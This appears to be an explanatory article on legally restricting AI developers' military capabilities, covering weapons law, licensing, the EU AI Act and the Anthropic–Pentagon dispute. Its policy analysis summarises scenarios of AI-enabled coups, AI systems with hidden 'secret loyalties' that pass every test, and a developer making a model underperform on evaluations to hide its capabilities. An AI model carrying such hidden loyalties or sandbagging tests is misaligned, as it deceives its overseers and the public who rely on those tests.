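# Restricting the military capabilities of AI developers and enforcing the limits through reporting, inspection and licensing

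## What it means to limit the military capabilities of an AI developer

An AI developer is a company or other organization, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains advanced general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Restricting a developer's military capabilities means putting legal limits on its ability to design, make or direct weapons, or to direct armed force. This includes its ability to carry out offensive cyber operations, which involve breaking into other people's computer systems to spy on them, disable them or take them over.

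Limits on military capabilities have a long history, but they have mostly applied to states and territories. The Allies disarmed Germany after both world wars, and a 1920 treaty forbids naval bases and fortifications on the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. Demilitarisation is the general term for a legal ban on military forces, installations or activity in a state or territory. A company is a more unusual subject for such limits because it has no territory, it operates under a government that may well want its weapons, and nearly everything it makes has civilian buyers.

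Some people who want such limits fear that a private developer could build up military power of its own. Others fear the government that would impose the limits, since whoever controls what developers may build could end up controlling all of it.

### Holding force, making weapons, supplying armies

A limit can bar an AI developer from having its own armed force, from designing or making weapons, or from supplying armed forces. Each of these bans needs different rules.

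The law can forbid an AI developer from keeping a large force of armed drones, because the company has no commercial need for one, and inspectors who get into its warehouses can count the drones. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an Oxford organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that about 10,000 armed drones might be enough to seize a country's key sites and intimidate its key people. The limit is less clear for robots with ordinary commercial uses. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a collection of invented scenarios that end in human extinction, imagines robotics companies whose ordinary robot fleets become able to defend company property. In that scenario, people argue over whether this counts as a military capability, and legislatures fail to decide.

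Designing weapons is harder to forbid, because the same capability can be useful for both attack and defence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model it considered too dangerous for public release because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* recounts that Anthropic gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. A ban on the capability would also have ruled out using the model for these repairs. A more workable approach is to regulate who may use such a model, for what, and with whose permission.

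When an AI developer supplies the military, its customer is the state. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes how Anthropic resisted Pentagon demands in early 2026 and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. The dispute was over the terms on which a government could use a product, which no inspector could have settled. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) points out that the United States cannot normally compel a company to work for it, apart from rare use of the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence. The rules on supply are therefore mostly in contracts and procurement policy, and Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered faster and riskier ways of buying new technology to create an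 "AI-first" force.

A company that owns no weapons could also gain power by supplying AI systems to the army. Davidson and his colleagues worry about AI systems with "secret loyalties", which would pass every test and enter military service but actually obey someone at the company that trained them.

### The argument for limits

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case for restricting private developers. Most of the routes to a coup it describes depend on the state's military having automated much of its fighting. The automated systems could be made to obey one person, have secret loyalties built in, or be hacked. One route, which Davidson calls "self-built hard power", requires no military automation because a private group builds its own armed force outside the state's military.

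The argument starts from the difficulty of building a private army today. The work takes many people a long time and is visible to others, so a government would shut it down long before the army could challenge a national military.

Advanced AI would speed up weapons development by supplying the researchers. If AI systems come to need only as much computing as the human brain for the same amount of thought, a single project in 2030 could run between one and ten billion copies, by one estimate. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. In weapons research, that workforce could do more in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Robots would then make it possible to produce the weapons unnoticed, because a factory without workers has nobody in it who might call a journalist. A rough estimate puts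 the cost of running a humanoid robot at $18 an hour, which could fall below $1 with mass production.

In one illustrative scenario, a company automates its own AI research and progress speeds up. It replaces all its employees, invents years' worth of technology in months, takes in trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. The government, worried about monopoly, tries to break the company up. The chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials. He then declares himself acting head of state while drones patrol the capital.

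A few battalions have often been enough for a coup when the rest of the military stayed out of it, so a force like that would not have to defeat the army. On AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that soldiers want to be on the winning side, so plotters mainly have to make everyone believe the outcome is already decided. It would be a stretch to apply Singh's account directly to a company. The account describes officers guessing what other officers will do, and an army that would have split over a rebel general might unite against drones from a corporate factory.

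Davidson described to 80,000 Hours two ways a company could gain military power. In the secret version, a few factories that supposedly make industrial robots are making military drones. This violates a weapons ban from the first day, and the problem is detecting it. In the open version, the company spends years expanding into materials, construction, energy and robotics, with everybody's approval because the economy is booming. It makes no weapons until it switches production over within a few months, and it might not even have to switch if everyone could see that it was able to. A ban on weapons would catch nothing in the open version until it was nearly too late.

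One proposed rule is that once AI-enabled weapons research becomes powerful enough, it should not be pursued without substantial oversight, and "certainly not by private actors alone". This is much weaker than a ban, because a developer could still do weapons research under government supervision, as arms manufacturers do. Companies and outside auditors would test models for skill at military research, and supervision would tighten as that skill grew. A factory for general-purpose drones would also get close oversight if it could quickly and discreetly switch to making autonomous weapons, whatever its owners intended. The proposal is explicitly preliminary, and someone would still have to define "powerful enough".

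### The government as the danger

The same authors think that putting the state in charge of military AI and keeping companies out of it could be just as bad as the drone scenario. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Robots programmed simply to obey the commander-in-chief would not refuse, and Davidson told AXRP that programming them that way might be perfectly legal under current law.

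Davidson also thinks the politician has some advantages over the executive. A company that plants secret loyalties has to hide them from any test that someone may invent later, even five years on, while a president can act openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step. He sees considerations on both sides about which danger is more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists the two together: a dictator's loyal army and police force of drones, and an automated military that a non-state actor builds from scratch.

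This is why the rule also says that small groups of officials should not pursue such research unless other government bodies oversee them, a condition that people who cite the rule against companies could easily omit. The authors want the legislature and the executive to supervise military AI research, several competing companies to supply the systems, and no single person to command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. They advise against merging AI development into one national project unless other risks force it, because outsiders would know too little to audit the project, it would have less reason to share what it had without rivals, and one hidden flaw would spread through everything the government used. They grant that a single project might be easier to secure and less prone to racing.

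Other proposals spread control more widely. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) favours a coalition of democracies, so that no single country controls superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions would require two-thirds majorities, and leaders of every founding member would hold kill switches for the data centres. Its author supports this plan tentatively and concedes that regulated private companies would carry less risk of concentrated power. The plan summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* would let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability.

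*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) fairly objects that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one should explain why the usual means of correction would fail. For companies, Forethought's explanation is that secrecy and speed would defeat regulators. For governments, it is that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup may be strong enough to dismantle the oversight first, which Forethought admits is also a problem for its proposal. It hopes that safeguards already in place would be hard to remove, and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who never act without an easy chance.

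### How much of it exists in late 2026

Sceptics object that the coup scenario depends on technology nobody has. Davidson and his co-authors agree that the abilities they describe were far beyond those of April 2025. Davidson told AXRP that a coup from a set of automated factories relies on the "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that a small group probably will not seize power in the United States, because power is widely spread today and those who hold it can see the danger coming, but he would not put the chance below 1%.

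The software half of the scenario has advanced considerably since then. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) wrote in August that researchers at the leading companies had largely stopped writing their own code, that models were producing original proofs of long-open mathematical problems, and that the US government had briefly put export controls on Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking ability. He still judged that current systems were not close to AGI, which he defines as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost.

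Physical automation has hardly started. The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* (2026) reports that the world had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, and that most plants are still far from running without people. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical automation to come after the surge in AI research and to go more slowly, beginning with a stage in which AI directs human workers. That stage matters for enforcing military limits because human workers can report what their factories make.

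Binder calculates from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year and would need no defence workers to build an arsenal. On the way to full automation, even with AGI, total production would take several years to double for the first time, and robot output would climb from near zero to tens of millions of units over a few years. The months in Forethought's scenario therefore look too short to build a giant industrial base, but they may be enough to build 10,000 small drones, which a large manufacturer could already produce. Today the manufacturer would lack AI that could design the drones and fly them as a fighting force without human staff, and a way to keep the project secret.

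Cyber operations are the exception. If offensive hacking counts as a military capability, as most armed forces would say it does, then at least one private developer has had a formidable one since April 2026, which it acquired by improving a general product. The post on Mythos notes that Anthropic alone decided who could have the model and who could use it to defend themselves, under no agreed public criteria. This falls well short of a coup, since Forethought's hacking scenario requires an army full of autonomous weapons to hijack. But cyber capabilities already raise the question of when oversight should begin.

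### The tools, and the trouble with dual use

Any limit has a few parts. One is a prohibition, which makes an activity unlawful outright, as existing law does for private possession of some weapons. A prohibition is easy to write, but it does not by itself reveal who is breaking it.

A reporting duty requires the developer to disclose what it is doing. The strictest form is the declaration, in which the restricted party states what it has and does, and inspectors compare what they find with that statement. Forethought wants developers to disclose what their models can do, even models used only in-house, as well as who uses them and with how much computing power. But the developer writes the report, and a dishonest executive could hide a model's capabilities by having it underperform on tests.

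A routine inspection is a planned visit to a declared site to check a declaration. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, on suspicion of a violation. Either can miss a violation, so the useful measure is detection probability, the chance that a given inspection effort finds a violation that exists.

A licence is permission that a developer must get before starting an activity. The authority can attach conditions to it and can withdraw it. A penalty follows a violation and can be a fine, prison, the loss of a licence or exclusion from a market. The draft treaty in Forethought's 2026 note combines several of these tools. Members need the international body's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and they accept oversight to verify that the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. Countries that fall out of good standing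 lose all AI-related trade.

That threshold is very useful because it applies to something countable. Most military capability is not countable, because so much of it is dual use, meaning usable for both civilian and military purposes. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) argues that high-volume commercial markets for products such as robots, drones, chips and batteries increasingly drive both military and economic performance. An OpenAI paper on international security argues that general-purpose advances have historically often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons did. Its examples include the marine chronometer, built for commercial navigation, and the telegraph.

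Forethought proposes judging a machine by what it could produce, regardless of its purpose. This closes the loophole in the open version of the drone story, but a rule covering every factory able to make drones would apply to a good part of modern industry. Someone would have to decide how quickly a factory must be able to convert to drone production for the rule to cover it. Davidson expects companies to reply that their machines are "just general purpose robots", which would be true of most of the robots, most of the time.

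## What the law already forbids private developers to build

No law in the United States or the European Union bars AI developers as a group from building military systems, but they are subject to the same weapons laws as any other company. Legislators had to account for dual-use technology in those laws long before AI. The rules range from bans that no permit can lift to a requirement to register as an arms maker.

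### Weapons no company may build

US federal law bans private work on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from the first stage of development. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), anyone who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life. The Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011) makes it a crime to develop, produce, own or use a chemical weapon, or to assist anyone else in doing so "in any way", and it applies to corporations as well as individuals. The Code's *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons* forbids anyone, inside or outside the United States, to knowingly take part in developing or making an atomic weapon, except as part of the government's own programme.

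The atomic ban still allows the government to have the weapon. The chemical ban is stricter, because it allows federal agencies to hold a chemical weapon only until they destroy it and doesn't allow the army to develop new ones. People who fear the government as much as they fear developers should prefer the chemical model. But Congress passed that ban to carry out a treaty that bans chemical weapons altogether, and no such treaty covers military AI.

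Strictness can also vary within one field. For most pathogens, whether possession is a crime under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* depends on its purpose. Possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies carries up to ten years in prison. Laboratories must also register to hold agents that the government lists as especially dangerous, and unregistered possession carries up to five years even if the research is harmless. Nobody may produce, synthesise or possess the smallpox virus for any reason without the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and the minimum sentence is 25 years. This ban extends to any derivative of the main smallpox virus that contains more than 85% of its gene sequence, so a laboratory can measure whether it is breaking the law.

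These bans cover weapons and pathogens, not AI models. A developer whose chemistry model could help someone make nerve gas has not made a chemical weapon, and it has assisted in making one only if it did so knowingly. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) ranked the powers that the US government could use to track and license advanced models without a new statute. They put the biological and chemical weapons laws near the bottom and called their use unlikely. They ranked the Atomic Energy Act somewhat higher because it controls information about nuclear weapons, and put export controls and the Defense Production Act near the top. Their short answer was that existing powers could not add up to a full licensing system.

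Nuclear law offers one useful idea for dual-use technology, which is to ban one application and license another. A company may not build a bomb, but it may build a reactor if it gets a license under the U.S. Code's *License required*. This works because a reactor is a large, distinct object that an official can tell from a bomb.

### Weapons a company may build with permission

A private citizen may not own a machine gun made after May 1986. The eCFR's *Transfer and possession of machine guns*, the federal regulation as of July 2026, still lets qualified manufacturers make them for federal, state and local agencies, for licensed export, and as samples for dealers. A dealer who wants a sample must submit letters from government bodies expressing a need for the weapon or an interest in seeing it. Someone who invents a new machine gun for government use must show that an agency asked for the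 work. A manufacturer that closes down must first transfer its stock to a government body or another qualified business.

These rules would adapt quite easily to AI. For example, a developer could train a targeting model only at an agency's written request, and a developer that lost its licence or went bankrupt would have to hand the model over. The underlying ban is also in regular use. In *USA v. Kittson* (2025), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit affirmed a conviction under it, with one judge dissenting.

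Federal law restricts bombs less strictly than machine guns. The *Internal Revenue Code* classes bombs as "destructive devices", along with grenades, mines, rockets with more than four ounces of propellant and missiles with more than a quarter of an ounce of explosive. A private maker can lawfully build one if the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives approves the application and registers the device, and if the maker pays a $200 tax. The definition applies to each device separately and sets no limit on how many one owner may have. A drone that kills by flying into someone at high speed would probably not count, because it uses no explosive and fires no projectile.

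The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 forbids anyone to operate a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. The civil penalty is at most $25,000 per violation, which would hardly deter the trillion-dollar company in Forethought's scenario. The prohibition applies only to operating the drone, so a company could stockpile armed drones without violating it.

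Germany's constitution requires companies to get the Federal Government's permission to make, transport or market any weapon designed for warfare (Article 26(2) of the Basic Law, quoted in a Bundestag research paper). "Federal Government" here means the chancellor and ministers acting together, although they can delegate the decision to individual ministers.

Under Germany's War Weapons Control Act, a company needs a licence before it produces, acquires, transfers or transports a weapon of war, and no applicant is legally entitled to one, according to BMWK, the German economics ministry. The English translation of the *War Weapons Control Act (Kriegswaffenkontrollgesetz, KrWaffKontrG)* also has sections on refusing a licence, revoking it and compensating the holder after a revocation. The German text of the Act on the website of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2018) bans nuclear, biological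 and chemical weapons outright, so they cannot be licensed.

Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, reports that struggling civilian manufacturers, including car suppliers, are considering a move into weapons as the German defence budget rises towards €158.8 billion in 2029. Under the Act, they would commit a crime if they started production without a licence. Davidson imagines the same conversion in the open version of his drone story. But the licence is required only for making weapons, so a factory that could switch within weeks but has not done so does not need one. Forethought would put that factory under supervision for the ability alone.

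### Registers of arms makers

The US Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires arms makers and exporters to register with the State Department, which is less demanding than requiring a licence to manufacture. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), this duty covers anyone in the business of making or exporting items on the US Munitions List, the government's catalogue of military goods and software. Manufacturers must register even if they make a listed item only once and never export anything. Registered companies pay an annual fee, keep records for five years and report changes in their ownership and leadership. Registration does not give them the right to export, which requires a separate licence.

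The government learns from registration who makes arms before it has any reason to suspect them, but registration does not let the State Department decide whether a company may make arms. An AI developer might well avoid registering, because companies that make items solely for experimental or scientific purposes, including research and development, are exempt. The developer could argue for years that its military model was still an experiment.

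### Private armies

State militia laws restrict armed groups rather than weapons. In 1879 Herman Presser led about 400 rifle-carrying members of a German-American workers' society through Chicago. Illinois law forbade any "body of men" outside the state militia and the US Army to associate as a military company, or to drill or parade with arms, without the governor's licence. A court fined Presser $10, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886). In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Court recognised an individual right to own guns, but also said that the Second Amendment does not stop states from prohibiting private paramilitary organisations.

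More than half the states have similar statutes today, and about half punish paramilitary training meant for civil disorder. Of American laws, these come closest to banning private groups from building their own military power, because forming the force is itself an offence, whatever weapons it carries.

The statutes assume that an army consists of people. An executive with 10,000 drones and no recruits has not obviously assembled a "body of men", or of "persons" in newer versions. A prosecutor could argue that the company's employees are the body. That argument would weaken as the company replaced its employees with AI, which is when the danger would be greatest. Legislatures could fix this by adding a sentence that counts autonomous weapons under common private control as a military company.

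### Four definitions and one invented developer

All these laws must separate military work from other work, and they do so in four ways.

Some laws use a list, and any item on it counts as military whatever its owner wants it for. Under ITAR, intended use alone does not determine whether an item is covered. In occupied Germany, the Allies' Control Council Law No. 25 listed forbidden fields of research. According to German Customs, an item goes on Germany's War Weapons List if it can cause destruction and serve as a means of force in armed conflict between states. Lists are easy to apply but go out of date, so the original German bill in the Bundestag let the government revise the list by decree, with the upper house's consent, as science and military technology advanced.

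Other laws depend on what the maker designed the item for. Article 5 of Switzerland's War Materiel Act (Omnilex, *War Mat Act*) covers equipment specifically designed or modified for combat and not generally used for civilian purposes. ITAR applies a similar test to many parts and software, but it exempts anything developed as a general-purpose product.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. Under its "general purpose criterion", which the U.S. Code copies, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. The ban therefore covers newly invented poisons without anyone updating a list. The condition on quantity makes the rule enforceable, because inspectors can measure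 how much of a chemical a plant holds even though they cannot observe intent.

A ban defined by purpose can also cover far too much. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* defended the chemical weapons conviction of Carol Anne Bond, who had put toxic chemicals on the car door and mailbox of her husband's lover and caused a minor burn. The Supreme Court decided in 2014 that Congress had not meant the statute to cover such a local crime.

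Under machine-gun law, legality depends on the user. Police may keep a gun in their armoury that it would be a crime to keep in a private house. The law must identify which objects it covers before it can restrict who may have them, so a user test must always be combined with one of the other tests.

Suppose a developer called Larkfield sells a model that controls fleets of drones, one that finds software vulnerabilities, one that plans chemical syntheses, and a general assistant. The table shows which of these products each definition of military work would restrict, assuming legislators extended the definition to AI where it does not yet apply.

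| Model | Listed item | Special design | Intended purpose | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone control | Yes, if the list covers swarming software | Only a version built for combat | Yes, with proof of a plan to attack | Yes, unless a government is the customer |
| Vulnerability finding | Not without a new entry for the capability | No, if the skill came from general training | Only when someone plans an attack | Yes, if only vetted defenders may use it |
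| Chemistry | The chemicals, but not the model | No | Yes, if Larkfield knowingly helps a weapon maker | Yes, if only vetted chemists may use it |
| General assistant | No | No | Rarely, and only for particular uses | No, without ending general sale |

The drone-control model shows that a weapons list can cover too much or too little. The US Munitions List has long included flight-control systems that let drones swarm, and it describes swarming partly as staying together and avoiding collisions. Read literally, this covers software for an aerial light show. The German list, in Messe Berlin's *Excerpt from the Law for the Control of Military Weapons (KWKG)*, has entries for missiles and for combat aircraft with integrated weapons systems. These entries cover machines, not software, so Larkfield could perfect its software in Germany and need a licence only when it began to build armed aircraft.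 A purpose test would work better here than for the other three models because drones leave physical evidence. If Larkfield's delivery business needs 500 drones and it owns 10,000, there is reason to ask what the rest are for.

There is no such evidence for the vulnerability finder, whose purpose may not be decided until someone has read the results. Existing US computer-crime law punishes breaking into a computer, but not having the ability to do so. Of the four tests, only restricting users addresses the danger beforehand, and Anthropic did roughly this voluntarily with Mythos. But it leaves Larkfield itself, which nobody can exclude, with full access to the model.

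Existing law comes closest to covering the chemistry model, because knowingly helping someone make a chemical weapon is already a crime. But a company that answers questions through an automated service usually knows nothing about the people asking. The type-and-quantity condition does not help either, because a model that could design ten poisons takes up no more space than one that could design none. Regulators would need to check something other than quantity, such as the data Larkfield trained the model on, the tests it ran or the laboratory equipment it connected to the model.

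The general assistant passes nearly every test, which is a problem because Larkfield might have only one model that does all four jobs. Definitions based on the product work only if the military product is separate from the civilian one, and a general-purpose model can be both. The law would have to regulate what a developer does with the model: whom it gives access to, what it further trains the model to do, and which machines it connects the model to.

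*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of this sort. A military system would get extra oversight if it needs modern AI methods to function, with the risks of error they bring, and if the AI contributes to decisions about lethal force, even when a human approves the final decision. This would cover Larkfield's drone model once it helped choose targets, and its general assistant once it advised a commander on a strike. It would cover the vulnerability finder only if lethal force was involved. Because the definition applies only to systems that are already military, it would help more with regulating an army's AI than with discovering a company's secret military AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry that governments unsure of what matters will restrict civilian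 research far too broadly.

The most workable rules for private developers probably combine a list of armed machines, user restrictions for a few dangerous capabilities, and a purpose test for anything the list misses.

### Limits in a founding charter

An institution can also limit itself. Under its 1953 founding convention, CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The same article requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

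The two duties in CERN's convention support each other. The convention excludes work done to meet a military need, and its publication requirement makes secret work hard to carry out. Nuclear physics was highly dual-use in 1953, but the convention does not try to separate harmless physics from dangerous physics. CERN's founders accepted that they could not stop armed forces from learning from the published papers.

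CERN's charter is durable because it is a treaty that can be changed only if all member states agree. A company's charter is much weaker. In Delaware, where many US developers have incorporated, the board and a majority of the voting shares can usually amend it. If a company breaks its charter, its dealings with outsiders usually remain valid, and it is mainly shareholders, directors and the state's attorney general who have standing to object. An executive who planned a private army would presumably already control the board or keep the plan from it. Publishing everything is also a poor safeguard for a developer whose models are dangerous in other people's hands.

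A government can override an institution's promise too. Many German universities adopted "civil clauses" that committed them to peaceful research, but in 2024 Bavaria banned its universities by law from having them. A charter is therefore most useful for a joint international laboratory, as some have proposed for AI, where several governments would have to consent before one of them could turn the work to military use.

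### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI across the economy but excludes the military. Under Article 2(3), it does not apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. The preamble gives two reasons for this: national security remains the member states' responsibility, and international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

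The word "exclusively" keeps most dual-use products under the Act. If Larkfield sells one drone-control system to both farmers and armies, the Act applies to it. If an army buys the farmers' version and uses it for reconnaissance, the Act does not cover that use. If the police later borrow a system Larkfield built for the army, the Act applies to the police use.

None of the AI Act's requirements apply to a purely military system, including those on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A targeting system may therefore face fewer AI-specific rules in Europe than software that sorts job applications. The exclusion covers private entities as well as armies, so the Act would not apply to autonomous weapons built by a company. The company would still have to follow national weapons law, such as Germany's, and the laws of war if it used the weapons in an armed conflict.

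The EU AI Act's military exemption leaves a smaller gap for general-purpose models than for the AI systems built on them. Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, for which the Act sets separate duties. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which under the EU's 2025 code of practice include help with chemical and biological weapons and with offensive hacking. A developer that sells its model to civilians cannot escape these duties by also selling it to an army. The duties require the developer to manage the danger but do not forbid it from building a model with these capabilities.

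### What the US Constitution would allow

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts would treat two strict policies: government approval before a developer trains or releases a model, and government secrecy for dangerous AI research. Both authors favour restricting dangerous AI. The paper is about safety in general, but a military limit raises most of the same questions.

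The objection most likely to defeat a ban outright is that the president or an agency acted without Congress. The Supreme Court's "major questions doctrine" requires clear authority from Congress for rules of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing qualifies. They consider the Defense Production Act a risky basis for a ban because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, whereas a ban would restrict supply. A statute authorising the ban would remove this objection.

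The argument that code is speech is harder to judge. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that treated his encryption program as a munition and required a licence to publish it. A federal district court agreed that his source code was speech, but no decision in the case binds courts nationally. Mark and Scher conclude from this and later cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and no human reads. Critics can reply that a language model's weights exist to produce language, so the model's function is hard to separate from its expression.

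Free speech protections do not cover an armed drone, and they would not defeat a ban on holding weapons or connecting a model to them, because such a ban regulates conduct. Courts have also upheld rules on software that does something dangerous, including files for 3D-printed guns. An appeals court upheld a requirement that sellers of trading-advice software register, which suggests that ITAR-style registration is fairly safe from a free speech challenge.

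Licensing the release of a model is riskier. If the model counts as speech, the licence restrains speech before it occurs, and courts would require clear criteria, a prompt decision and access to a judge, and would make the government justify any refusal. Congress could write these requirements into a statute, so the objection would affect the licence's design but would not prevent licensing. Congress could not copy the German system for anything that counts as speech, however, because nobody is entitled to a licence under that system, which leaves officials too much discretion.

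A military limit also raises a First Amendment problem that a general safety test might avoid. A rule against models that give instructions for weapons restricts text because of its subject, which makes the rule "content-based". The government must then show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government can sometimes show this. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training in peaceful activities for two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States.

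A ban on publishing military AI research is the measure that courts would be most likely to strike down under the First Amendment. The government would have to prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a test it failed in 1971 when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 it persuaded a district court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power as the bomb's had been. Mythos has since strengthened the argument for blocking publication of hacking methods, but a court would still want evidence about the particular paper.

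Due process would affect how officials act more than what they may forbid. Before revoking a licence, the government normally has to give notice and hold a hearing before an impartial decision-maker. It can act first in an emergency, as the Supreme Court allowed in 1908 when Chicago wanted to seize spoiled food. Mark and Scher advise Congress to specify when a developer acquires a right to its licence, and to make licences expire so that nobody gains a permanent claim. They also warn against singling out one developer without a rational, documented reason.

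Making new rules can also be slow. By their account, an ordinary rule can take up to 90 days of White House review, then 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. Approval to collect the same information from ten or more companies can take up to 208 days. Rules that concern military functions are exempt from the comment period, so a regulator of military AI might move faster than a general AI regulator.

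Mark and Scher do not discuss the Fifth Amendment's takings clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Older case law favours the government. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer got no compensation when statewide prohibition made his brewery almost worthless, because the state had stopped a use it judged harmful and had not acquired the property. Modern courts also consider the size of the loss and what the owner could reasonably expect when investing. A developer that had spent billions on a lawful military model would therefore have a better claim than one that started after Congress announced a ban.

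In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay farmers for the part of their raisin crop it required them to hand over. The government would therefore probably have to pay a developer if it ordered the developer to hand a military model to the army, but would probably owe little or nothing if it only ordered the developer to stop using the model. Either order could stand, because the usual remedy for a taking is money.

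## Supplying armed forces: company refusals and government demands

Armed forces rarely need to seize a developer's model, because most developers will sell. No US law stops an American developer from supplying the US armed forces, and export licensing restricts only what it sends abroad. A developer may also refuse to sell, or sell on conditions. Anthropic insisted on two conditions, and the Pentagon responded by excluding it from defence work. As of early December 2026, one federal court has struck down part of that exclusion and another has upheld the rest, so a developer can refuse, but the government can penalise it for refusing.

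### Promises that companies made and dropped

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill people without a human deciding on each target. Signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. About 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organisations signed, including Google DeepMind. The pledge does not provide for inspections or penalties. It also does not cover most military uses of AI, such as surveillance, hacking and suggesting targets for a person to approve.

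Google had made a broader promise the month before. About 4,000 of its employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Its new AI principles ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms, though the company said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas. In February 2025 Google deleted both exclusions, which, unlike CERN, it could do without anyone else's consent. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

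Other developers also loosened their restrictions on military use. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company replaced the phrase with a narrower ban on developing weapons and harming people. By mid-2025 it had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Meta's standard terms for its Llama models forbade military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors.

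Anthropic also accepted military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of it. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy was looser for the Pentagon than for the public, and allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development as another permitted use.

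By the end of 2025, the leading American developers were all willing to supply the military, and the remaining disagreement was over particular uses.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's Pentagon policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, though a better model could resolve that objection. Its objection to surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because it argued that AI can do things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

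In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services.

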